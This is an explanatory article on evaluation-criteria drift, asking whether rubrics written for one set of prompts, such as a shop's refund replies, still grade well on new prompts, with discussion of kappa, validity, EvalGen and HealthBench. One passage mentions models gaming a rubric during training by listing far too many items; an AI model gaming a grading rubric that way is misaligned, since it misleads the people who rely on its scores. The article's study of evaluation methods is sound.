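# Evaluation-criteria drift: whether rubrics written for one set of prompts hold on unseen prompts and inputs

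## What a rubric is, and what it means for one to hold on new prompts

A rubric is a list of requirements for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays. People who evaluate large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) adopted them because much of what these models write, such as a medical explanation or a reply to an angry customer, has no single right answer. A rubric splits the vague question of whether a response is good into smaller questions that a grader, now often another LLM, can answer one at a time.

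Rubrics have spread quickly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that use them. The largest, HealthBench, has 48,562 requirements written by 262 physicians. Developers also train models on rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the basic method. Each response gets a score on every requirement, a weighted sum of those scores becomes the reward, and training pushes the model toward responses with higher rewards. A badly chosen requirement can therefore change how the model behaves, as well as make its scores wrong.

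Whoever writes a rubric has particular questions in mind, and usually some model answers to look at, but the rubric is then used on questions that nobody looked at when writing it.

### From refunds to warranties

Take an online shop that sells kitchen appliances and has a language model answering its support chat. Each customer question is a *prompt* and each reply a *response*. Most questions last month concerned refunds, so the support manager read a hundred of those exchanges, noticed what set the good replies apart, and wrote it down. Every requirement on the manager's list is a *criterion*. The list, together with a rule for turning passes and fails into a grade, is the *rubric*. Three of the criteria read:

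- The reply promises nothing that the shop's written policy does not allow.
- The reply states how many days the money will take to arrive.
- The reply lets the customer go ahead without asking what is wrong with the item.

The rubric includes the no-questions criterion because this shop takes back anything within thirty days for any reason, and the manager had seen too many replies that questioned customers who just wanted their money back.

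Nobody at the shop has time to grade thousands of replies, so a second language model, the *judge*, marks each one pass or fail on every criterion. To check the judge, the staff grade a sample by hand, and their grades serve as the *reference labels*. Pass or fail is the simplest format, but *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, also allows ordered levels and unordered categories. For ordinary pass-or-fail criteria, it adds up the weights of the criteria a reply passes and divides by the total weight. With three equally weighted criteria, a reply that passes two scores 67%.

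Now the shop applies the same rubric to warranty questions. A customer writes that her eight-month-old kettle has stopped heating.

The policy criterion carries over, even though the warranty policy is a different document. A reply that promises a new kettle when the policy offers only a repair is bad for the same reason as one that promises a refund after the deadline.

The criterion about the money no longer applies, since a repair involves no payment to the customer. If the instructions require a verdict, the judge will still produce one. It may fail the reply for leaving out the number of days or pass it because nothing in it is wrong, but neither verdict provides any information about the reply. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework includes a "cannot assess" verdict, which they meant for responses that contain too little information, but it suits this case too. The user then decides how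 that verdict affects the score. A warranty reply that passes the other two criteria scores 100% if this one is dropped and 67% if it counts as zero.

The no-questions criterion is the one to worry about, because its failure is hard to notice. A judge can easily tell whether a warranty reply asks what is wrong with the kettle, and a second judge would probably agree. The manager wanted replies that don't waste the customer's time, and asking nothing was a fair sign of that on refund questions. But the shop repairs only certain faults, so a good warranty reply asks whether the light comes on before it tells the customer to mail the kettle. Asking nothing is now closer to a sign that the reply will waste the customer's time, and the rubric gives credit for it. Allowing a "cannot assess" verdict doesn't help, because the judge can assess the criterion.

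### Agreement, and why 90% can mean nothing

The shop checks whether the judge can stand in for the staff by measuring their *agreement*, the share of replies to which both give the same grade. Suppose the staff pass 90 of 100 refund replies and fail the other 10, and the shop tries out two judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies passed, of the 90 that the staff passed | 90 | 85 |
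| Replies failed, of the 10 that the staff failed | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement with the staff | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

Judge A is useless because it passes every reply, and its agreement is 90% only because most replies are fine. Judge B at least catches half of the bad ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing LLM judges, notes that lopsided labels are common in safety evaluations, where a judge can look accurate just by giving the majority verdict.

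Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that two graders would reach by chance if each handed out passes at their usual rate without reading anything:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Judge A passes 100% of replies and the staff pass 90%, so chance agreement is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.90. The observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is zero. Judge B passes 90% of replies, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and negative when they agree less often than expected by chance.

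Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most cases, if nearly all of those cases get the same verdict. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show this in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, using two examiners' verdicts on whether 60 dogs were fit to breed, based on the left eye. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but 52 of those were a shared yes and only one a shared no, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the agreed cases to split 27 to 26 and left the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77. They suggest reporting agreement on each verdict separately alongside kappa. In the original data, agreement was 94% for yes and 22% for no, which is much more informative than the kappa of 0.18 alone.

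This matters when comparing two sets of prompts, because the share of good replies will rarely be the same in both. If Judge B still passes 94% of good replies and fails half of the bad ones, its agreement drops from 90% to 72% on prompts where half the replies are bad, while kappa stays at 0.44. Where only one reply in a hundred is bad, agreement rises to 94% and kappa falls to 0.13. The judge is no better or worse in either case. *Balanced Accuracy* also criticizes kappa, and goes further by treating any correction for chance as irrelevant once the true labels are known. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good replies passed and the share of bad ones failed, so it is 50% for Judge A and 72% for Judge B whatever the mix. The argument is sound if the reference labels are true. Staff opinions about support replies don't fully meet that condition, but reporting the two rates is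 good practice anyway.

Many published figures are still for plain agreement, a practice Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) criticize in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a popular collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, and their kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance may not explain the whole gap between the two measures, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie.

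### Reliability and validity

A grade is *reliable* if repeating the grading gives the same result, and *valid* if it means what its users take it to mean. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

Norman and colleagues found that judges can be self-consistent and still be influenced by the order of the answers. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that ignored the order would favor each position half of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for self-consistency on repeated runs, yet departed from that even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points respectively. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, reports that averaging repeated calls to a judge made its scores steadier but no more accurate. Agreement with the staff is better evidence than self-consistency, though it supports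 validity only as far as the staff's own grades track the quality of the replies.

In educational testing, the American profession's joint standards define validity as how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) cites this definition in looking back on a century of dispute over the term. By this definition, validity depends on how the scores are used, so the shop's rubric can be valid for refund replies and invalid for warranty replies, even with the same wording and the same judge.

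For a single criterion, validity means that a pass or a fail reflects the quality the criterion names, on every prompt that its author wants it to cover. Psychologists have a formal idea that comes close, *measurement invariance*. *Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI systems with human tests, gives a definition that goes back to Meredith in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score on a test item, ξ is the true level of whatever the item measures, g is the group a person belongs to, and F is the distribution of scores. The condition requires that people at the same true level y have the same distribution of scores in every group. If we replace people with replies and groups with types of prompt, it describes a criterion that holds. Replies that respect the customer's time equally well should be equally likely to pass whether the question concerns a refund or a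 kettle. The no-questions criterion violates this badly. Testing the condition requires a separate measure of quality, in practice the reference labels, because ξ can't be observed directly.

In psychometrics, "criterion validity" means correlation with an outside outcome, called the "criterion". A college entrance exam has it if scores predict first-year grades. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies the vocabulary of psychological testing to LLM benchmarks, uses the phrase in this sense. So does *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared scores on a seven-part rubric with sales conversions on a Chinese matchmaking platform and found that some parts were much more strongly associated with conversion than others. This differs from the validity of a criterion in a rubric. Warranty replies that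 ask no questions might well be associated with higher sales next quarter, but the no-questions criterion would still be a bad measure of whether a reply respects the customer's time.

### Three changes that people call drift

"Drift" has become a loose word in this field, and it covers at least three different events.

Graders sometimes change the criteria as they read more outputs. The support manager reads another twenty replies, gets tired of the apologies, and adds a criterion that a reply should apologize no more than once. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this *criteria drift*.

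Sometimes the criteria stay the same but the prompts change, as when criteria written for refund requests are used to grade responses about a broken kettle. Even if the judge applies the criteria consistently, a pass no longer means what it did for refund requests.

Grades can also change when the rubric and responses stay the same, because the team has switched to another judge model or the provider has updated the old one without notice. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following many instructions over a long conversation, gave identical saved responses from 14 models to three judges. The average pass rate was 68.1% under Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% under GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% under GPT-5.5. Two of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, were only 1.8 points apart, less than the gap between any two judges' averages. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that an upgrade within one model family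 moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Subtracting a constant won't always correct for the change, because a new judge can also rank the responses differently, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out.

A change of judge is fairly easy to isolate. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the current judge regularly rescore a set of items that humans have already graded. Because the items and human grades never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades has to come from the judge. In Li's experiments, this method detected a silent version change in all 60 runs.

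Usage varies even more outside these three. Shan and Shao use "criterion drift" for a risk that arises when a rubric and the model in training keep updating each other, while the survey that counted the 28 benchmarks uses "contextual criterion drift" for a bias of judges. It is safest to check what changed and what stayed fixed each time the term appears.

Whether a rubric holds on new prompts is a question about fixed criteria and changing prompts, but changes to the criteria or the judge can also affect the answer. Graders who revise their criteria while reading refund replies are fitting the rubric to refund replies, possibly without noticing. If the provider updates the judge in the week the shop starts grading warranty questions, agreement may fall because of the update, and the shop will attribute the drop to the rubric.

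### How much of the agreement remains

The rubric's *visible prompts* are the refund questions whose replies the manager read. Suppose the judge, using the finished rubric, agrees with the staff on 90% of those replies. The central question is how often they will agree on replies to prompts the manager never saw.

There are reasons to expect rubrics to hold less well on new prompts. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes domain experts and lay users who refined and added criteria after seeing model outputs. It leaves open how much of this was a real change in what they wanted and how much was a response to the peculiarities of those outputs. To the extent that they were responding to peculiarities, there is no particular reason to expect the new criteria to apply to other prompts.

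Results from Norman and colleagues give some idea of how much agreement can change, although they compared judges rather than rubrics and used benchmarks that test different things. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost level, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.49. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness instead of preference, Llama fell to 0.28 and Claude rose to 0.88, a gap that could not have been predicted from the MT-Bench figures.

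## Writing criteria while reading outputs, and why the criteria change

The support manager read a hundred refund exchanges before writing any criteria. This is a sensible start, since it is hard to say what makes a reply good without having seen some bad ones. But the criteria then depend on which replies the manager happened to read.

### The EvalGen study

Shankar and colleagues ran into this problem while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as short Python programs or instructions for a judge. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those grades.

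Two rates describe how well a finished set of checks matches the human grades. *Coverage* is the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check, and the *false failure rate* is the share of good outputs that fail at least one. The researchers measured both on two test pipelines, one that extracts information from doctor-patient conversations and one that writes product descriptions for Amazon listings. They graded every output themselves but gave EvalGen only 16 of the grades for each pipeline. For comparison, they ran SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human input, and gave it all the grades.

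| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (bad ones) | 84 (27) | 84 (27) | 100 (49) | 100 (49) |
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

Letting a person choose the criteria clearly helped with the product descriptions. Still, the medical checks missed two thirds of the bad outputs, and the product checks failed 39% of the good ones. The researchers had raised the limit on false failures to 40% for the product pipeline because SPADE found no workable set of checks at 10%.

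The term "criteria drift" comes from the user study that followed. Shankar and colleagues recruited nine people who had built products on language models and watched each use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. The model under evaluation, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. It was not supposed to extract hashtags.

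Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them required extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any response with an entity that wasn't. After seeing how much the responses varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns.

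Participants also disagreed about the hashtag rule. If a tweet contained #Nike, one participant wanted Nike left out of the list, while another accepted Nike without the #. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and so matched only the second person's grades. A third participant started to rethink the rule after seeing outputs of both kinds, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." A fourth admitted that they had twice given a thumbs-down to an output that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. When the researchers asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

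Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. They conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that another hour or two would settle the criteria, because participants were adjusting them to a particular model's behavior and would adjust them again for a new model or prompt. They compare this to the courts, where the law is never quite settled because new cases keep coming in.

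The catch-22 is convincing, and anyone who has marked essays will recognize it. The claim that criteria never settle is more of a conjecture. The sessions were short, and a participant who wanted to add a criterion halfway through had to finish the process and start again. All nine participants were experienced developers, all but one worked on the same task, and the study ended before anyone deployed anything. Nobody needed the lists of entities for anything, which may also matter, because people with a real product and customers might have been slower to move from "all" to "most".

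### Discovering a preference or adapting to the outputs

The participants may have realized that they had never needed every entity to be a proper noun, in which case the new criterion is an improvement and should work on other tweets too. Or they may have gotten used to a model that couldn't return only proper nouns, in which case the new criterion mostly describes what GPT-3.5 Turbo did with those 100 tweets.

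*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* addresses this question directly and is better suited to answering it, because its participants wrote criteria before seeing any outputs. They were ten experts (five dietitians and five math teachers) and ten lay users who had been clients of a dietitian or had gone to a tutor or teaching assistant for help. Each person worked through three prompts from one field, such as a request for diet advice from someone with Crohn's disease. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone. They then read three responses, by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and spent about fifteen minutes revising their criteria and adding new ones. Five language models did the same exercise.

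When the experts had seen only the prompt, they based their criteria on their training. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and worked out acceptable calorie deficits. Lay users cared more about plain language and layout. The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt.

After reading the responses, people wrote about as many new or revised criteria as they had written before, but on somewhat different subjects. The dietitians at first wrote no criteria about whether a response was easy to understand, but afterward wrote an average of 4.2 each. Experts in both fields also began to ask for things like bulleted lists.

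Some of this change looks like discovery, since experts and lay users often added a criterion because a response was wrong or left something out, and noticing an omission takes some idea of what should have been there. The models rarely did this. Their new criteria tended to describe what the responses already contained. For example, one criterion gave credit for pointing out the sugar in a particular supermarket brand of cereal.

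Other changes look more like adaptation. The criteria of experts, lay users and models became more alike, often because they all asked for something that one of the responses already did. For example, after one response began by telling the user that the cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required responses to say right away whether a product is ideal. The researchers suggest that people who see the same evidence tend to revise their beliefs in the same direction. They compare the models' behavior to overfitting, where a system learns the quirks of its training data.

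Convergence doesn't settle the matter, because an answer that starts with the verdict may be better, and seeing one is a good way to find out. A single revision can also reflect both a person's own preference and the particular outputs they read. One dietitian read a response that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and added a criterion that ruled out those two diets. She had another criterion against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so the objection to restrictive diets was clearly her own. But the new criterion names only the diets in that response, so a response that recommends a juice cleanse would pass.

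Everyone in this study read the same three responses. A better test would give two groups of graders the same prompts but different outputs. The two groups' criteria should end up similar if people are discovering what they want, but should differ in the same ways as the outputs if people are adapting to what they read.

Psychologists have experimental evidence that the mix of cases a person sees can shift their threshold. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, participants who saw fewer clear symptoms of mental illness began to count symptoms they would otherwise have excluded, although the effects were small. By analogy, a grader who sees mostly good outputs might become pickier, and one who sees many bad outputs might become more forgiving, which would fit the move from "all" to "most". The shift can also go the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification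 of blast cells* notes that people searching for something rare usually become less willing to report it, and that the direction can depend on whether they learn after each case if they were right.

Some changes in grades are noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. They included one idea in both rounds without telling the raters. The correlation between the two ratings of that idea was only 0.59, where 1 means perfect consistency. They calculated that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to be confident that the person had changed their mind. The weight the raters gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

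Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to pick the ideas for the second. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the idea repeated in both rounds rose by 0.44, so there was no sign that the tuning had helped. They call this rise drift in human standards. I'm not sure the evidence supports that, since chance could explain the rise, but repeating an idea was a good precaution. The EvalGen study had no similar check, so some of its changed grades may not reflect changed criteria.

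### What teachers already knew

Shankar and colleagues point out that instructors often update their rubrics to cover common errors as they mark more assignments. In Gradescope, a popular grading program, a change to a rubric item applies to every answer the marker has already tagged with it, according to the University of Leeds' staff guide, *Gradescope Marking*. An instructor can therefore change an item from three points to two without regrading those answers. But when an instructor adds a new item, somebody still has to reread the earlier answers to see which ones it fits. Instructors can also lock a rubric to prevent changes during grading, an option announced in Chapman University's *New Gradescope Feature* (2025).

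Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, explains why a list of criteria written in advance falls short. A marker sometimes finds that an essay's overall quality doesn't match its rubric score because the rubric omits something that matters a great deal in that essay. Sadler calls the missing criterion an emergent criterion. It can't count toward the grade, because the teacher has in effect promised students that only the published criteria will.

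Sadler explains such cases by treating any list of criteria as a sample from a larger pool. Rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he collected more than 50 from published lists. Some pieces of work will always have important features that the sample left out. The listed criteria also don't have a fixed meaning in advance, since words like "coherence" get part of their meaning from the work being marked.

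He also proposes a way to test whether a list of criteria is complete enough. You try to find or invent a piece of work that is outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, and another that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. If you can't come up with either, the list is complete enough. The manager's refund rubric would fail this test once someone thought of a reply that kept to the policy, gave the number of days and asked no questions, but was very rude.

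Sadler's observations come from conversations with academics, so they show that emergent criteria occur but not how often. He recommends reconsidering holistic grading, where the marker judges the work as a whole, but he also criticizes the way it is usually practiced, in which markers can grow more lenient or severe as they work through a pile. His argument still supports the discovery reading, because a quality missing from the list can have been part of what the teacher valued all along.

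Unlike teachers, evaluators of language models don't have to announce their grading criteria in advance, so they can add an emergent criterion whenever they like, provided they apply it to every model they compare. But a teacher with sixty essays to mark can revise the rubric and reread them all, and then it doesn't matter much whether the rubric suits only those essays. The shop's rubric has to work on replies to customers who haven't written in yet.

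### Later studies and tools

Researchers have since seen criteria change in other settings. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 practitioners a chat-based tool for scoring résumés, essays, product listings or emergency patients. The participants again discovered their criteria gradually as they looked at the model's scores, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" This is a useful replication on new tasks, but it isn't fully independent because several of the researchers also worked on EvalGen.

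*Who's Keeping Score?* presents Attune, a system that drafts criteria by comparing records with one another, so users don't have to start from a blank page. Users can also score particular cases themselves, and Attune tracks how well its scores match theirs through later revisions. One of the 12 had complained that there was no way to follow what happened to résumés already inspected in detail.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who graded chatbot answers over successive rounds using criteria they were given. They became more familiar with the criteria and reinterpreted them, but did not necessarily grade more accurately. In one set of answers, they seemed to value length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. If they had been free to rewrite the criteria, they might well have added those preferences.

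Language models can also revise rubrics without people. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model adds criteria during training as new errors show up in the outputs. Many of the added criteria asked for evidence or practicality, and others were meant to stop the model from gaming the rubric, for example by listing far too many items. The paper presents these additions as an improvement, and they may be one for training. But in the dietitian study, the models stuck most closely to the outputs in front of them, so a person should probably check what an automatic reviser adds.

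### Keeping a revision log

Revising criteria is unavoidable and often good. An evaluator needs a record that shows whether a revision made a criterion clearer or more lenient. The procedure here combines advice from several of these studies.

The criteria start as a draft written from the prompts alone. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* recommends this for experts, so that the criteria reflect their professional standards before any response can influence them. This seems to conflict with the EvalGen study, where people who chose criteria first wished they had looked at outputs first. But the draft doesn't have to be good, because it only records what the evaluator wanted before seeing what the model could do. To make that record clear, each criterion should come with a sentence explaining its purpose. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a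 workflow for building evaluation datasets that also starts with a baseline rubric. Expert comments are then used to strengthen its criteria, and new ones are added only where the comments reveal a gap.

The evaluator then reads a varied sample of outputs, ideally from several models and from every type of prompt the rubric is meant to cover. One EvalGen participant wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples first. Twenty is a reasonable start, but a failure that occurs in 5% of outputs has a 36% chance of not appearing in a random sample of that size (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Shankar and colleagues compared ways of choosing 16 outputs to grade, and got better checks when they picked outputs by how likely they were to be bad than when they picked at random.

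Every revision goes into the log with the output that caused it, the reason, and the earlier verdicts it changes. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which has a language model revise rubrics from expert comments, offers a useful set of categories for revisions: adding a criterion, splitting or rewriting one that is too broad, clarifying when one applies, and merging or removing duplicates. Suppose the manager's draft requires a reply to state how many days the money will take to arrive, and gives the purpose as "the customer knows when to expect the money". After 40 replies, part of the log might look like this.

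| Reply that caused the change | New wording | Reason | Effect on earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 14: "You'll have the money by Friday, June 12." | The reply gives the number of days or a date. | A date tells the customer the same thing. | 3 fails become passes |
| No. 27: "Your refund will arrive shortly." | The reply says that the money is on its way. | Hardly any replies are more specific. | 11 fails become passes |
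| No. 33: asks for the item back but gives no address. | New criterion: if the customer has to return the item, the reply says where. | The customer can't act on the reply. | 4 replies fail it |

The changes after replies 14 and 27 both turn fails into passes, so telling which one lowers the standard requires looking at the criterion's purpose, which is to let customers know when to expect their money. A date does that, so accepting one after reply 14 only clarifies the criterion. The change after reply 27 lowers the standard because it accepts wording like "shortly" or "on its way", which doesn't tell the customer when the money will arrive. The reason given for that change also suggests a lower standard, since it is about what the model usually writes rather than what the customer needs.

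The manager may have actually decided that timing doesn't matter, perhaps because the banks make it unpredictable. Then the purpose should change too, and the log should record the change, because pass rates from before and after are no longer comparable. If it isn't clear which kind of change happened, a colleague who hasn't read the other replies can judge the affected ones from the purpose alone. This check doesn't work for the move from "all" to "most" proper nouns, because the lists of entities had no purpose outside the study.

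Filling in the last column means regrading the earlier outputs after each revision. Doing this in batches is easier than editing the rubric while grading a reply. A participant in *iRULER* (2026), a study in which people wrote rubrics and revised essays with them, said judging the rubric and the essay at once felt like "my brain was splitting in two". It also helps to include some old replies unannounced, as Zhang and colleagues did with their repeated idea. If the manager reverses 2 of 20 verdicts on criteria whose wording hasn't changed, a revision that reverses a similar share may have had no effect.

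The finished log is also useful to other people. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation guidelines for LLM judges, asks anyone who proposes new criteria to explain how they validated them, and anyone who reuses criteria to consider the setting those criteria were written for.

Finally, the evaluator needs to choose a stopping rule in advance. Otherwise, it is tempting to stop when the agreement figure looks good, and repeated revision tends to inflate that figure. A simple rule is to stop after 30 randomly chosen outputs in a row require no revision to the rubric. If 10% of outputs still required revision, a given run of 30 would have only about a 4% chance of requiring none (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The real assurance is a little weaker because the evaluator keeps going until a run succeeds. The evaluator then freezes the rubric so it can be checked on prompts that nobody has read. A successful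 run is evidence only about the kind of prompt in the sample. Hundreds of refund replies could require no revision to the no-questions criterion, and it would still be wrong for the customer with the broken kettle.

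## Choosing between general and prompt-specific criteria

The no-questions criterion fails on warranty questions because the manager worded it for refunds. The manager could write a separate rubric for every customer question, and the one for the broken kettle would require the reply to ask whether the light comes on. Or the manager could keep a single rubric and reword the criterion to say that the reply should ask only for what the shop needs to know before it can act. The shop needs no more information to handle a refund, but for the kettle it needs to know whether the light comes on.

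The reworded criterion belongs to a *general rubric*, a single set of criteria for many prompts. The kettle rubric is *prompt-specific*. A rubric writer can also start from general criteria and adapt them to each prompt by picking out the ones that apply or filling in details.

The wording of a general rubric must pick out the same quality in replies to new prompts that nobody has read. The reworded criterion may be less safe than it looks, because the judge has to work out what the shop needs to know. A judge without the repair policy may well pass a reply that never mentions the light.

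A prompt-specific criterion has to work on only one prompt, but it still has to work on unseen replies. The writer's skill also has to carry over to new prompts. Ten good rubrics about kettles and toasters are a reason to trust the same writer's next ten if those are also about toasters, but less of a reason if they are about espresso machines. When a language model writes the rubrics, its instructions have to work on unseen prompts, just as general criteria do.

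This affects what an agreement figure means. Suppose the judge agrees with the staff on 90% of replies. If the judge used a general rubric, that figure measures agreement under the same criteria the shop will use tomorrow. If it used prompt-specific rubrics, the shop won't need those criteria again unless another customer asks the same thing, so the figure is evidence about tomorrow's grades only if the rubric writer stays equally good.

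Scores are also harder to compare across prompts. A reply that gets 60% on the kettle rubric may be better than one that gets 60% on a toaster rubric if the kettle rubric is harder. This doesn't matter when two models answer the same prompts, but it makes it hard to tell whether a model handles kettles better than toasters.

### The argument among teachers

Teachers were arguing about this in the 1990s. In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics*, Popham (1997) criticized both rubrics that are too specific and rubrics that are too general. In one of his examples, a test question shows a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and asks which materials people had to invent before such bottles could come into wide use. Every criterion in its rubric was about that picture. Popham accepted that such criteria make scoring faster and more consistent between scorers, but he called them essentially worthless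 for teaching because they don't help anyone with a different question. He was equally critical of rubrics so general that they define an "advanced" answer as a superior one.

He wanted three to five criteria, each naming a teachable part of the skill and usable on many similar tasks. His criteria for drawing graphs were accuracy, the title and the labels. He was willing to accept less agreement between scorers if that was the result.

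Research on scoring supports the point Popham conceded. Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of 75 studies, *The use of scoring rubrics*, concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they are specific to the topic, score each criterion separately, and come with sample answers or scorer training. It also concluded that rubrics don't make judgments valid by themselves. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) likewise found that scorers with a rubric tend to interpret student work fairly similarly, and recommended more research on validity.

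The two sides mostly disagree about what a rubric is for. Popham objects to specific criteria mainly because students are supposed to learn from a rubric, and his essay has no data on how well criteria transfer. His objection matters less to a shop that only grades replies, although it applies again if developers train a model on the rubric. The finding about reliability applies to the shop too, because two judges will nearly always agree on whether a reply asks about the light.

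### HealthBench uses both kinds

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, is the best-known large set of prompt-specific criteria. It has a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark. Each criterion has positive points if it describes something a good response does, or negative points if it describes something a response should avoid. A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of all the positive points.

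*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reprints the physicians' rubric for a message from someone in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric gives 10 points for advising the user to arrange immediate transport with the staff, and 7 for saying to raise the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. It subtracts 10 for recommending maneuvers that people in labor can't perform on themselves. A general rubric is unlikely to include these criteria.

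HealthBench also has 34 shared criteria, called consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search answers. Of the 41,180 criteria applied, 85% were specific to one conversation, and answers had fewer than two shared criteria on average.

Each criterion is also labeled with one of five broad qualities, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. With these labels, evaluators can tell that a model is weak on completeness, even if the criteria check for different missing facts in each conversation.

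The shared criteria are much easier to check against human opinion. According to *Does the Citation Matter?*, HealthBench's published file contains 60,896 physician grades, all on the 34 consensus criteria, or about 1,800 per criterion. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) cites the result of checking GPT-4.1, the usual judge, against physicians. It agreed with them at least as well as the average physician did in five of HealthBench's seven themes. This is reassuring about the shared criteria, but users have to assume that the judge does equally well on the prompt-specific ones and that the physicians wrote those criteria well.

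There is some evidence on the second assumption, and it suggests that expert writers are fairly dependable, at least on medical facts. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports an audit of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. The researchers set aside 150 criteria on non-medical matters such as formatting, and found a supporting passage in a clinical guideline for 881 of the other 985 (89%). Guidelines contradicted 28. A language model did the matching, and the researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3%, so some of those 28 may be the model's mistakes.

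### Do specific criteria help a judge?

Dhole and Agichtein compared four levels of rubric detail on a subset of HealthBench. Several Qwen models graded answers using no rubric, the five broad qualities, 37 criteria shared across many conversations, or the physicians' criteria for the specific conversation. Each model scored a good and a bad answer to each conversation, and the researchers counted how often the good answer scored higher.

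The conversation-specific criteria consistently did best, and the 37 shared criteria also beat having no rubric. But judges often decided that both answers met the shared criteria, so many pairs ended in a tie.

The test probably exaggerates the advantage of specific criteria because of how the researchers made the bad answers. They had a model answer each question while following the rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. Such an answer will miss most of what the question's own rubric requires, but may still be clear, polite and complete in a general sense. An otherwise relevant answer with one dangerous mistake would be a harder and more realistic test.

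Even these pairs aren't easy for every judge. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) tested a DeepSeek model as the judge on 255 of the conversations. Using the physicians' own criteria, the model scored the good answer strictly higher in only 56% of pairs. The other 44% includes any ties as well as pairs where the bad answer scored higher.

Specific criteria can also be too specific. In Dhole and Agichtein's tests, answers written by physicians earned only 37% of the available points on average under the physicians' rubrics. The judge was a small model and no doubt made some mistakes, but good answers will also lose points for omissions when a rubric lists everything an expert can think of.

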